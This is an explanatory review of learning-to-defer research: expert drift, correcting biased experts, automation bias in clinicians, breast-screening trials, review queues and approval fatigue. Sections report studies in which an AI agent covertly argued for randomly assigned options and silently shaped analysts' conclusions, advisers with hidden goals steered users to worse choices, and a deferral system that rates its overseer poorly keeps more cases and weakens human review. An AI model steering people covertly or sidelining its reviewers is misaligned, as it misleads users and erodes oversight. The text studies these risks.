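The recurrent system improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points, and the simpler system did about as well. Most of the gain remained when the recurrent system received no feedback about the expert. It had mainly learned when this expert would be good or bad, which worked because the expert's performance changed over time in the same way in training and testing.

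Mou and colleagues also changed the expert's accuracy curve after training. When they lowered accuracy by a further 15 points for five steps, the recurrent system's advantage during those steps fell from 3.3 to 2.4 points for annotator 454, from 2.2 to 0.7 for annotator 1004 and from 0.9 to 0.2 for annotator 54. Feedback became more useful during the drop, but added at most 0.6 points. When they extended the session by ten steps and lowered annotator 54's accuracy by ten points, the recurrent system did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time.

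A separate test replayed the annotators' real answers in place of simulated ones. The recurrent system's advantage was 3.8 points for annotator 454, 1.8 for annotator 1004 and 0.8 for annotator 54. Each annotator gave only 200 answers, so the 0.8-point advantage could be due to chance. The replay shows that the gains persist when an expert's errors depend on the image as well as the time. It does not show that the systems can predict a new session, because Mou and colleagues built the accuracy curves from the same answers.

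The simulated expert's accuracy on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset changed over a working week, following a pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The study compared each draft with the version that senior staff approved. Drafts matched the approved versions less closely as the day went on, with a partial recovery around midday.

Mou and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random image with a disease finding gets a higher score than a random image without it. Averaged over 14 findings, the recurrent system scored 0.836 and the system that ignored time scored 0.792. With a second pattern, from an emergency department, the scores were 0.806 and 0.774.

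However, these gains depended on exaggerated drift. Mou and colleagues first scaled the drift to the range of accuracies measured for individual radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%, but this was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week. They therefore amplified it until the expert's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform. The experiment gives an ordinary radiology department more reason to measure drift than to expect a gain from modelling it.

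In all these tests, the expert's accuracy followed a set curve regardless of how many cases the system deferred. Real fatigue also depends on the workload the system creates.

### Correcting the answer instead of accepting it

Besides accepting a biased expert's answer or doing without it, a system can correct the answer if the expert's errors are predictable. In one of Tailor and colleagues' simulations, an expert was right only 1% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and the system learned never to defer to them. If the system had reversed the expert's answers instead, they would have been right 99% of the time.

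*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to numerical predictions. Suppose a forecaster is always 3 degrees too high. Tomorrow's temperature will be 15 degrees, the machine predicts 13 and the forecaster would say 18. If the loss is the squared error, plus 1 for consulting the forecaster, using the machine's prediction gives a loss of 4, and using the forecaster's gives 9 + 1 = 10. Asking the forecaster and subtracting 3 gives a loss of only 1.

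The system has to learn the correction while deciding whether to keep consulting experts. Early on, the correction is poor, so a useful expert can seem not worth consulting. If the system then stops asking, it cannot learn that the expert is useful. Montreuil and colleagues' method therefore favours experts whose value is still uncertain, and gives less weight to early results that an unfinished correction may have distorted. The correction is a cubic function of the disagreement between the expert and the machine, and the system sets it before seeing the answer.

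They proved that over T rounds, the total cost exceeds that of the best rule of this kind by at most an amount that grows like √T × log(T + 1), so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that each expert's best correction follows a fixed formula, that simple linear models describe the expected errors, and that asking a question doesn't change the answer or the outcome.

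On four data streams, three of them based on real weather records, the method's loss was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. All the experts were simulated or other machine-learning models. The system also learned the true outcome in every round, which is normal for weather forecasts but often not for diagnoses. A radiologist, unlike a sensor, may also start to answer differently after learning that the system adjusts their answers.

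The same idea applies to biased yes-or-no answers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients in one group have pneumonia, and the radiologist answers "pneumonia" for 285 of them but also for 280 of the 700 healthy patients. The radiologist is right on only 70.5% of this group, so a classifier with 80% accuracy would keep these cases. Yet the radiologist's "no pneumonia" answers are right in 420 of 435 cases, or about 97%. Treating the answer as evidence would let the hospital rely on a "no" and order another test after a "yes". But the radiologist would no longer decide the case, and the system could overrule them.

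### A system that rates its own overseer

The accuracy figures leave out a risk of adapting to a weak expert. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their system keeps more cases when it rates the expert poorly, which can weaken human oversight when the system's own answers are wrong. They recommend that experts remain able to override it.

If the estimates of p and q are both right, there is good reason to let the system keep more cases. An exhausted radiologist who is right less often than the machine adds errors, and their review offers little protection. But the objection is about what happens when the estimates are wrong. An overconfident classifier also keeps too many cases, and if the labels are biased, the system may be counting the expert's correct answers as errors.

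Such mistakes can then be hard to detect. A hospital with 1,000 images a day gets 200 chances to check the radiologist at 80% coverage but only ten at 99%, so it could take days to notice that a tired radiologist has recovered. With selective feedback, the classifier's errors on the other 990 images also stay hidden.

Tailor and colleagues' network-based system handled nearly 99% of cases without deferring to the expert when it had no examples of that expert's past decisions. They consider this safe because the system has no information about the expert, and it is safe if the classifier is reliable. But if the human's job is to check whether the classifier is reliable, a new reviewer with no record would get almost nothing to review.

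When a radiologist's estimated accuracy is low, the hospital could pass the cases to a colleague or give the radiologist a break instead of returning the cases to the model. It can also defer some cases regardless of the estimates. Mou and colleagues suggest doing this occasionally to check whether an expert has recovered, and the method in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* already makes its choices partly at random.

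Suppose the classifier is right on 88% of images and the radiologist currently on 80%. Sending a random 50 of the day's 1,000 images to the radiologist would cause about four extra errors a day. It would also give the hospital 50 fresh checks on the radiologist and, once the right answers were known, on the classifier. The training loss includes the four errors but not the value of the checks, so the hospital has to decide what share of images to send at random.

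## What people do with the cases they receive

The answers used to estimate q(x) usually come from experts who worked through every kind of case without a machine. The training methods assume that experts will do just as well on the same cases when a machine sends them. Mou and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting an expert's accuracy drift over a session, but deferral itself can also change how people judge cases.

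One reason is that deferred cases are harder on average. Suppose a radiologist is right on 97% of 900 easy X-rays and 77% of 100 hard ones, which is 95% overall. If the system defers only the hard images, the hospital gets 77% accuracy from someone it thinks of as 95% accurate. A good estimate of q(x) for each image accounts for this difference in difficulty, but not for how seeing only deferred images changes the radiologist's judgment. Suppose pneumonia appears in one in 20 of all images but in half of the deferred ones. A radiologist who notices this may start to diagnose pneumonia in images they would once have cleared.

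Knowing that the model has deferred can also affect a person's decision. A radiologist who learns that the model has deferred may look harder at the image, or may conclude that there is nothing clear to find. If they also see the model's tentative answer, they may adopt it. Answers recorded before the system existed can't show these effects.

### Telling people that the machine deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the message using wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. Motion-triggered cameras take huge numbers of pictures there, most of them empty. The task was to say whether an animal was present. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of past images and the AI on 97.2%. The rejector deferred about 1% of images, where the AI's score fell in an uncertain middle range. The researchers estimated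 that this would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to at most three. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

The researchers then asked 198 people, recruited online, to label 80 deferred images each, 20 under each of four conditions. They did not tell participants that the AI had deferred all 80. The last two accuracies in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

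| What the participant saw with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but did not record how long people spent on each image.

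Adding the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. This happened because people and the AI tended to find the same images hard. Without any message, participants already agreed with the AI on 69.6% of the images it got right but on only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so the prediction could mislead more people than it could help. Participants also moved towards the AI's answer more often when they were unsure of their own.

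The average loss from showing people the AI's prediction depends partly on how Bondi and colleagues chose the images. They balanced the sample so that the AI was right on exactly half, compared with 57.7% of all deferred images. Weighting the effects of correct and incorrect predictions to match that higher share reduces the loss from 1.8 points to about 0.7.

The same reweighting gives reason to doubt that these people should have received the images at all. Without seeing the AI's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. In the natural mixture, that is about 59.6% accuracy, only two points better than the AI's own 57.7%. Bondi and colleagues set the deferral rule using past labels from volunteers, who may have been more skilled than the participants recruited online. But the volunteers' 96% average was a poor guide to how hard the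 deferred images would be.

Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti images took the same survey. Both did better when they knew the AI had deferred, though their results differed in other ways. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold for every dataset or level of expertise.

### When the machine withholds part of its answer

In medicine, a model often answers several questions about one patient and may be unsure of only one. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 259 clinicians from nine US states. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's wrong output. One proposed remedy is to hide the outputs most likely to be wrong.

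The clinicians read descriptions of real patients admitted with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The AI scored each condition separately. Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For a random half of the clinicians, the software hid any wrong prediction and displayed "the model defers to you" in its place. To imitate an imperfect rejector, it also hid some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of the hidden predictions.

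The results below cover only the predictions that the rejector would hide, so the three rows compare decisions of similar difficulty.

| What the clinician saw | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's (mostly wrong) prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 points. Hiding those predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but the clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed. The remaining seven-point gap in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

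Before starting, the clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that a withheld prediction was not a prediction that the patient was healthy. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it that way, or that the conditions with a visible score came to mind more easily than the one without. The effect was concentrated among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work. Their rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points, compared with two points for the others. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

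The survey was an imperfect test of hospital practice because no patient's health was at stake. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. Even so, the result is directly relevant to the loss calculations used to train a rejector. Suppose 100 conditions need treatment and 100 don't, with a penalty of 10 for each missed treatment and 1 for each unneeded one. If all 200 are deferred, the clinicians' error rates when working alone give an expected total loss of 31 × 10 + 40 = 350. Their error rates after a deferral message give 42 × 10 + 41 = 461, almost a third more.

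The message helped in the wildlife study and led to undertreatment in this one. The two studies differ in who took part, how many questions each case had, and whether the AI withheld its output completely or only in part, so they can't show which of these differences matters. A designer has to test the message with the people who will receive it.

### Choosing what to send with the case

If extra information helps some experts and misleads others, the system could learn which information to send to whom. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of this in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. The system picks an expert and a source of advice together, before it sees the advice, and it can always choose to send none. The goal is to minimise the expected error plus the fees for the expert and the advice.

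The best rule first finds the cheapest source for each expert and then compares the experts. Suppose a hospital has two radiologists who charge the same, and a blood test costs the equivalent of 0.05 errors:

| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 0.20 | 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 |
| Radiologist B | 0.15 | 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19 |

Radiologist B is the better choice without the test, but if the test is available, the system should send the image to radiologist A and order the test. A rejector that chose the radiologist before choosing the information would pick B and miss the best combination.

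One natural surrogate loss for training such a system multiplies a term for choosing the expert by a term for choosing the advice. Montreuil and colleagues proved that two common versions of this loss are inconsistent, because an option the system would never use can still affect the ranking. The exponential version ranks experts by 2√(uv), lowest first, where u is the expected cost without advice and v is the expected cost with it. Suppose one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, because the advice misleads them, and another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice. But the formula gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second and doubles its expected cost.

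Treating each pairing of expert and advice as a separate option, as the extra-class loss does with deferral, is consistent, but it wastes data when some training records lack some of the advice. If half the records include a blood test, each of those counts twice and the rest count as zero. The estimated loss then varies with the number of tests in the sample, even if the expert's error rate with the test stays the same.

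Montreuil and colleagues' method uses one expert, working without advice, as a reference whose result appears in every record. It learns how often each pairing of expert and advice fails when the reference succeeds and when the reference fails. If these rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference fails on 20% of similar cases, the pairing's error rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 20%. They proved a consistency bound for this method. In tests on fact-checking with retrieved passages and on a task where the system could buy sensitive attributes, training with complete advice gave the lowest average loss on development data at every fee they tried. When they limited training to a fixed number of pieces of advice, buying only some of the advice for each record usually worked better than buying all of it.

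The method requires knowing how the same expert would answer the same case with and without a given source. A program can be run both ways, but a radiologist who has seen the blood test can't forget it. The theory also assumes that each expert responds to advice in a fixed way. People may respond differently once they have seen the machine make mistakes, and the proofs do not cover that.

### When the machine argues for one side

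People often assume that an expert still makes the decisions that have no single right answer when an AI agent does the rest of the work. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a randomised trial of that assumption, using its own agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts trained in causal inference (working out what effect a policy had) to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst then had to recommend expanding or closing the programme.

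Along the way they faced four choices of method on which competent analysts could disagree. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- adjusting for differences in yield levels or comparing changes over time
- assessing all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- weighting farms equally or by how much they produce

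For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip secretly decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions not to distort the data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the four choices of method, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A coin toss decided which side the agent took, and an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the toss favoured it. KIberblick reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

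The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the agent had already shaped the analysis behind that recommendation. In a check the researchers had not planned in advance, the sides the agent took on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

A supervisor would not have learned of this influence from the analysts' explanations. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory of their choices does not explain these results.

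Timing probably contributed. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to change.

The trial does not show that the analysts made mistakes, because both options were defensible every time. Following a well-argued suggestion can be reasonable in such a case. The sample was small, and the trial used one invented dataset. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The instruction to argue for one side may have made the agent more persuasive than an ordinary one. But an agent without that instruction still chose the same five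 options in 91% of runs, so analysts in many organisations could all lean the same way without knowing it.

Removing the agent would have made the work slower and more error-prone. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without.

Another experiment, published in September 2026, did include better and worse answers. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each choice had four options, one designed to be the best, and some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse one. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option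 by a factor of five to eight, yet between 76% and 87% of the people who used them called them helpful, which shows that a user's satisfaction is a poor test of advice. The participants were not experts and the advisers set out to mislead them, so the figures are weak evidence of how an honest system would affect a specialist.

This kind of reliance can remove most of the value of deferral. Suppose the machine is right on 60% of the cases it defers and a reviewer working alone would be right on 85%. If the reviewer adopts the machine's answer on 70% of those cases, whether or not it is right, and judges the rest independently, the system gets 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 85 = 67.5% of them right. The hospital pays for every review but keeps less than a third of the 25-point gain. If it then retrains the rejector on these answers, the reviewer will appear only slightly more accurate than the machine,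 and the rejector will learn that deferring adds little accuracy.

People who hand more of the work to an agent may also find the result harder to judge. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants with more expertise more often split the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less of the test as a result. Because the sample was small and participants chose how much to delegate, the study can't show that delegation caused the invalid solutions.

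According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. The trial tested neither suggestion. In a deferral system, asking first has the advantage of recording what the person thought before the machine could influence them. The hospital can use that record to estimate q(x), and can measure reliance by counting how often people change their answers afterwards.

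### Old records in breast screening

Mammography has the largest body of evidence on dividing cases between software and doctors. Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every exam, although most exams show no cancer. In the studies closest to true deferral, researchers applied a deferral rule to old exams and looked up what the radiologists had decided at the time.

*Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) describes *decision referral*, in which the software decides the exams on which it is confident and refers the others to a radiologist. One test used 82,851 exams from two German screening sites, including 2,793 with cancers that screening had found. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. With decision referral, it decided 63% of the exams. Compared with a single radiologist reading every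 exam, the combined system's sensitivity (the share of cancers it caught) was 2.6 percentage points higher, and its specificity (the share of healthy women it cleared) was 1.0 point higher.

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians) is a rejector that can be added to an existing diagnostic model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented it in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (2023). CoDoC learns from past cases at which confidence scores clinicians did better than the model. It needs only the model's score, the clinician's answer and the right answer for each case. In a retrospective test on UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with arbitration, while missing cancers at the same rate and reducing clinicians' work by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis,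 it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

These are large gains, and the readers were radiologists working in real programmes. But when they read the exams, they didn't know that the studies would later treat only some of those exams as sent to them by a machine. Both studies therefore rely on the assumption that failed in Jabbour and colleagues' survey. The labels also limit the sensitivity figure in Leibig and colleagues' test. They include only cancers that screening found, so a cancer that every radiologist missed could not count against the radiologists or in favour of software that spotted it.

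### A randomised trial of AI-supported screening

A prospective trial, which follows patients from the time of screening, can avoid both problems. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists.

*Augmentation or erosion* reports that the interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. For the full trial, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading work for radiologists.

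Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The latest results therefore cover *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. These include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI support. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its aim of showing that the rate was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

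MASAI is the strongest evidence in medicine that software can help direct radiologists' attention, but it did not test deferral. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. A human read every exam, so the software's coverage was zero. Using one reader for every exam instead of two would have halved the number of readings, so a 44% reduction is close to the most that this design allows. Decision referral can reduce readings further because some exams get no human reader.

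The trial's design also doesn't show whether radiologists found more cancers because the second readings went to the right women, because the software's advice pointed out suspicious areas, or both. Any automation bias among the single readers is part of the result too. This doesn't matter to a clinic that wants to copy the whole arrangement, but the results don't show what would happen if the clinic kept the triage and dropped the advice.

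In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each exam without seeing the software's result, and the software acted as a third reader. If its risk score was high enough, the exam went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading. It protects the radiologists' initial readings from automation bias, but two radiologists still have to read every exam.

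The MASAI trial assigned one reader to exams with a risk score from 1 to 9 and two to those with the top score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study that describes this rule, tested the version of the software used in MASAI on past Norwegian exams and found that 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10. The other 12.9% would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. If the software had cleared those exams by itself, nobody would have looked at them. A system that reports on normal exams without a radiologist, like the Vara software certified in 2026, needs a much stricter cut-off than MASAI's, and MASAI's results cannot show how safe that cut-off would be.

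## Too many cases: queues, budgets and approval fatigue

A deferral rule also has to fit the number of people available. The cost of a consultation, c, depends on how many cases are already waiting, although so far it has been a fixed number. An image sent to an idle radiologist takes up only that radiologist's time, but if 40 images are already in the queue, the new one waits behind them and delays whatever arrives next.

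### Budgets and workload limits

The simplest way to stay within reviewers' capacity is a fixed coverage budget. If a department receives 1,000 images a day and its radiologists can read 200, the designer sets coverage at 80% and picks the threshold that defers the 200 images where a radiologist's reading would help most. This works if every day is alike. On a day with 1,500 images, the same threshold defers about 300, and 100 of them are still unread in the evening. On a day with 500 images, it defers about 100, so the radiologists are idle half the time while the model decides cases they would have handled better.

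A department-wide budget also doesn't protect individuals from overload. If one radiologist is better than the machine and every colleague on all images, a rule without personal limits sends everything to that person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate limit for each person in each batch of cases, such as a day's work. The system needs these limits only when it assigns cases, so a change in the rota doesn't require retraining.

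Once people have limits, choosing the best person for each case in turn can waste a specialist. Suppose two fraud analysts each have time for one more case, with these chances of being right:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

A system that takes the cases in order gives case 1 to A, who then can't take another, and case 2 to B. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Giving case 1 to B and case 2 to A raises this to 1.80. Alves and colleagues therefore use a solver to search for the best assignment of the whole batch.

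They tested the method on synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and each of these went to either a classifier or one of nine simulated analysts. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it clearly beat a one-vs-all system that filled the analysts' quotas case by case. In the sixth, it was not clearly better than assigning cases at random. The two systems also estimated the analysts' accuracy differently, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from assigning the batch as a whole.

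Alves and colleagues warn that such a system could be unfair to its analysts. It may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose recorded accuracy then falls while colleagues with easier cases see theirs rise. Employers often judge analysts on these figures. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also provide better data for retraining.

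### When cases wait in a queue

Assigning cases in batches means holding them until each batch is complete. This works poorly for social media, where posts arrive continuously and can do harm while they wait. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's spring 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

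In their model, the system makes three decisions. When a post arrives, the system decides whether to leave it up or take it down, and whether to add it to the review queue. When a reviewer is free, the system chooses which waiting post they see. The reviewer can reverse the first decision, but until then a harmful post may stay visible or a harmless one may stay hidden.

Lykouris and Weng use a small example to prove that two obvious policies can do badly. One post arrives in every period, and reviewers finish a post in half of the periods. If the AI decides everything, the reviewers sit idle although they could have checked half the posts. If the AI sends every post to them, the queue grows by about one post every two periods. After 1,000 periods, about 500 posts are waiting, and a new post waits about 1,000 more periods, during which it may do all its harm. A fixed threshold has a similar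 weakness, because it sends the same kinds of post whether the queue is empty or full.

Their rule sends a post to review when

β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting.

Here r is the expected loss per period if nobody checks the AI's decision, and ℓ is the number of periods for which the post matters. The constant β sets how long a queue the system allows. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(number of types × longest lifetime). With four types and a lifetime of 400 periods, β is 1/40. The system then sends a post with r = 0.5 to review if at most five posts of its type are waiting, and a post with r = 0.1 only if at most one is.

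Review is most valuable for posts where even the AI's best choice has a high expected loss, and these are not always the posts whose average harm is closest to the borderline. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good. Their average is exactly on the borderline, but the AI's expected loss is only 0.05 whether it leaves them up or takes them down. Posts of another type have a 60% chance of doing 10 units of harm and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of good. Taking them all down is better on average than leaving them up, but it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a review is worth far more.

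Lykouris and Weng measured each policy's extra loss against a benchmark with the same review capacity. In the worst case, this extra loss grows in proportion to how long posts matter if everything is left to the AI or everything to humans, but at most with the square root of that time under their rule. If posts mattered four times as long, the worst-case extra loss would quadruple under either of the first two policies, while the bound for their rule would roughly double. They also proved that no deterministic rule can improve on this square-root growth in general.

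These results assume that the typical harm of each type of post is known in advance. If the system has to estimate it from reviews, a long queue can keep it from getting the reviews it needs. In one example, 95% of videos are harmful, but none have been reviewed. The scheduler favours long queues, and text posts always have the longer one, so almost certainly no reviewer ever sees a video and the system leaves them all up. Their remedy is a priority queue for types of post that the system can't yet classify confidently. It holds only one post at a time, so it can't use up the reviewers' capacity.

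### A cost that rises with the queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can answer questions or defer them to human experts. In the experiments, the model answers each question 20 times. The system takes the most common answer and uses the number of matching answers as its confidence level. It uses this level, the number of questions already waiting and how much of the session remains to decide whether to defer.

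The three costs are c_e for each wrong answer from the model, a fee for each deferred question, and a holding cost for each waiting question in every round. Questions still in the queue when the session ends keep adding holding costs until the experts answer them.

Let h be the model's accuracy at the current confidence level. If the system keeps the answer, the expected error cost is c_e × (1 − h). If it defers, the *marginal cost* M is the fee plus the expected increase in all future costs from making the queue one question longer. Saketos and colleagues proved that the best policy is to defer when

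c_e × (1 − h) > M.

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10 and the model is 80% accurate, so the expected penalty for answering is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the penalty for deferring is 1, the system sends the question to an expert. If a longer queue raises the deferral penalty to 3, the system keeps the question, although neither the model nor the expert has changed. The system now defers only when accuracy is below 70%, instead of 90%. It would still defer a question the model answers with 60% accuracy, because the expected penalty for answering is 4.

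Costs of 1 and 3 could arise if the fee is 0.75, each waiting question costs 0.25 a round, and the expert takes two rounds on average to finish a question. If the last question of the session goes to an idle expert, it waits an average of one round after the round in which it arrives, so M is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. If four others are ahead of it, it waits an average of nine rounds, so M is 0.75 + 9 × 0.25 = 3. For earlier questions, M also includes the delay they would cause to later ones.

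The system has to learn h from the experts' answers. This feedback is selective, and it arrives late because each deferred question has to wait in the queue. Using the model's average accuracy so far can go wrong. At a confidence level where the model is right 60% of the time, there is a 22% chance that its first three reviewed answers are all correct. The average is then 100%, so the system stops deferring such questions and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate.

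Saketos and colleagues' method instead uses the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviews as its estimate. For a session of 100,000 questions, 90 correct answers out of 100 give an estimate of about 0.68, and 900 out of 1,000 give about 0.84. If the system defers answers whose estimated accuracy is below 70%, it keeps deferring at this confidence level after 100 reviews but not after 1,000. The system therefore collects more evidence when it has little, though less readily when the queue is long.

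They measured *regret*, the extra loss compared with a policy that knows every accuracy from the start. If each confidence level's accuracy is clearly above or below the point at which the best decision changes, total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. Going from 1,000 questions to a million would roughly double it. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions times the number of confidence levels. A hundred times as many questions would produce roughly ten times the regret, or a tenth as much per question. They also proved that no other method can do much better in general.

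In simulations with small language models, how much learning helped depended on how informative the agreement between answers was. On two sets of mathematics questions, a system that treated agreement as a true probability did about as well as the pessimistic method. On medical exam questions, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. Trusting agreement on these questions led to 20 to 65 times the regret of a less cautious version of the pessimistic method.

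Both queueing models assume that human reviewers are always right. If the expert in the example is right only 85% of the time, deferral adds an expected loss of 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 to M. The total is 2.5 even when the expert is idle, so the system should keep the question. But its estimate of h would also be wrong, because it treats the expert's answers as correct. On yes-or-no questions where the model and the expert make independent errors, the model would appear to be right 71% of the time instead of 80%, so the system would defer more questions to the expert.

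### What 1,053 testers approved

Reviewers can also become less reliable as requests pile up. The resulting decline in scrutiny is called *approval fatigue*. The best data on it come from coding agents, which ask the user for permission before running a command. Asking for approval differs from deferring a decision, but it uses the same human attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

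The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check, which can block destructive or irreversible commands without asking the user, blocked it in 937 of the same cases, or 89%. The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue can explain only part of this failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Many may never have read the prompts closely. The later drop may also have other causes. For example, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest workers.

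Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. This is discouraging if human review is meant to catch what an automated check misses. But the testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones, so the result doesn't show how well they would do if they saw only a few doubtful commands.

The experiment has other limits. Anthropic sells the product and published the result in an announcement that it was making the automated check the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't show how individuals differ or whether they improve after a mistake. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *Human oversight of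 agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that much of the research on human oversight relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, and this experiment is also a study of that kind.

Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to refuse the agent when the question seems worth their attention. The gap doesn't directly measure fatigue, because most commands are safe and users may reject a harmless plan just because they want something else.

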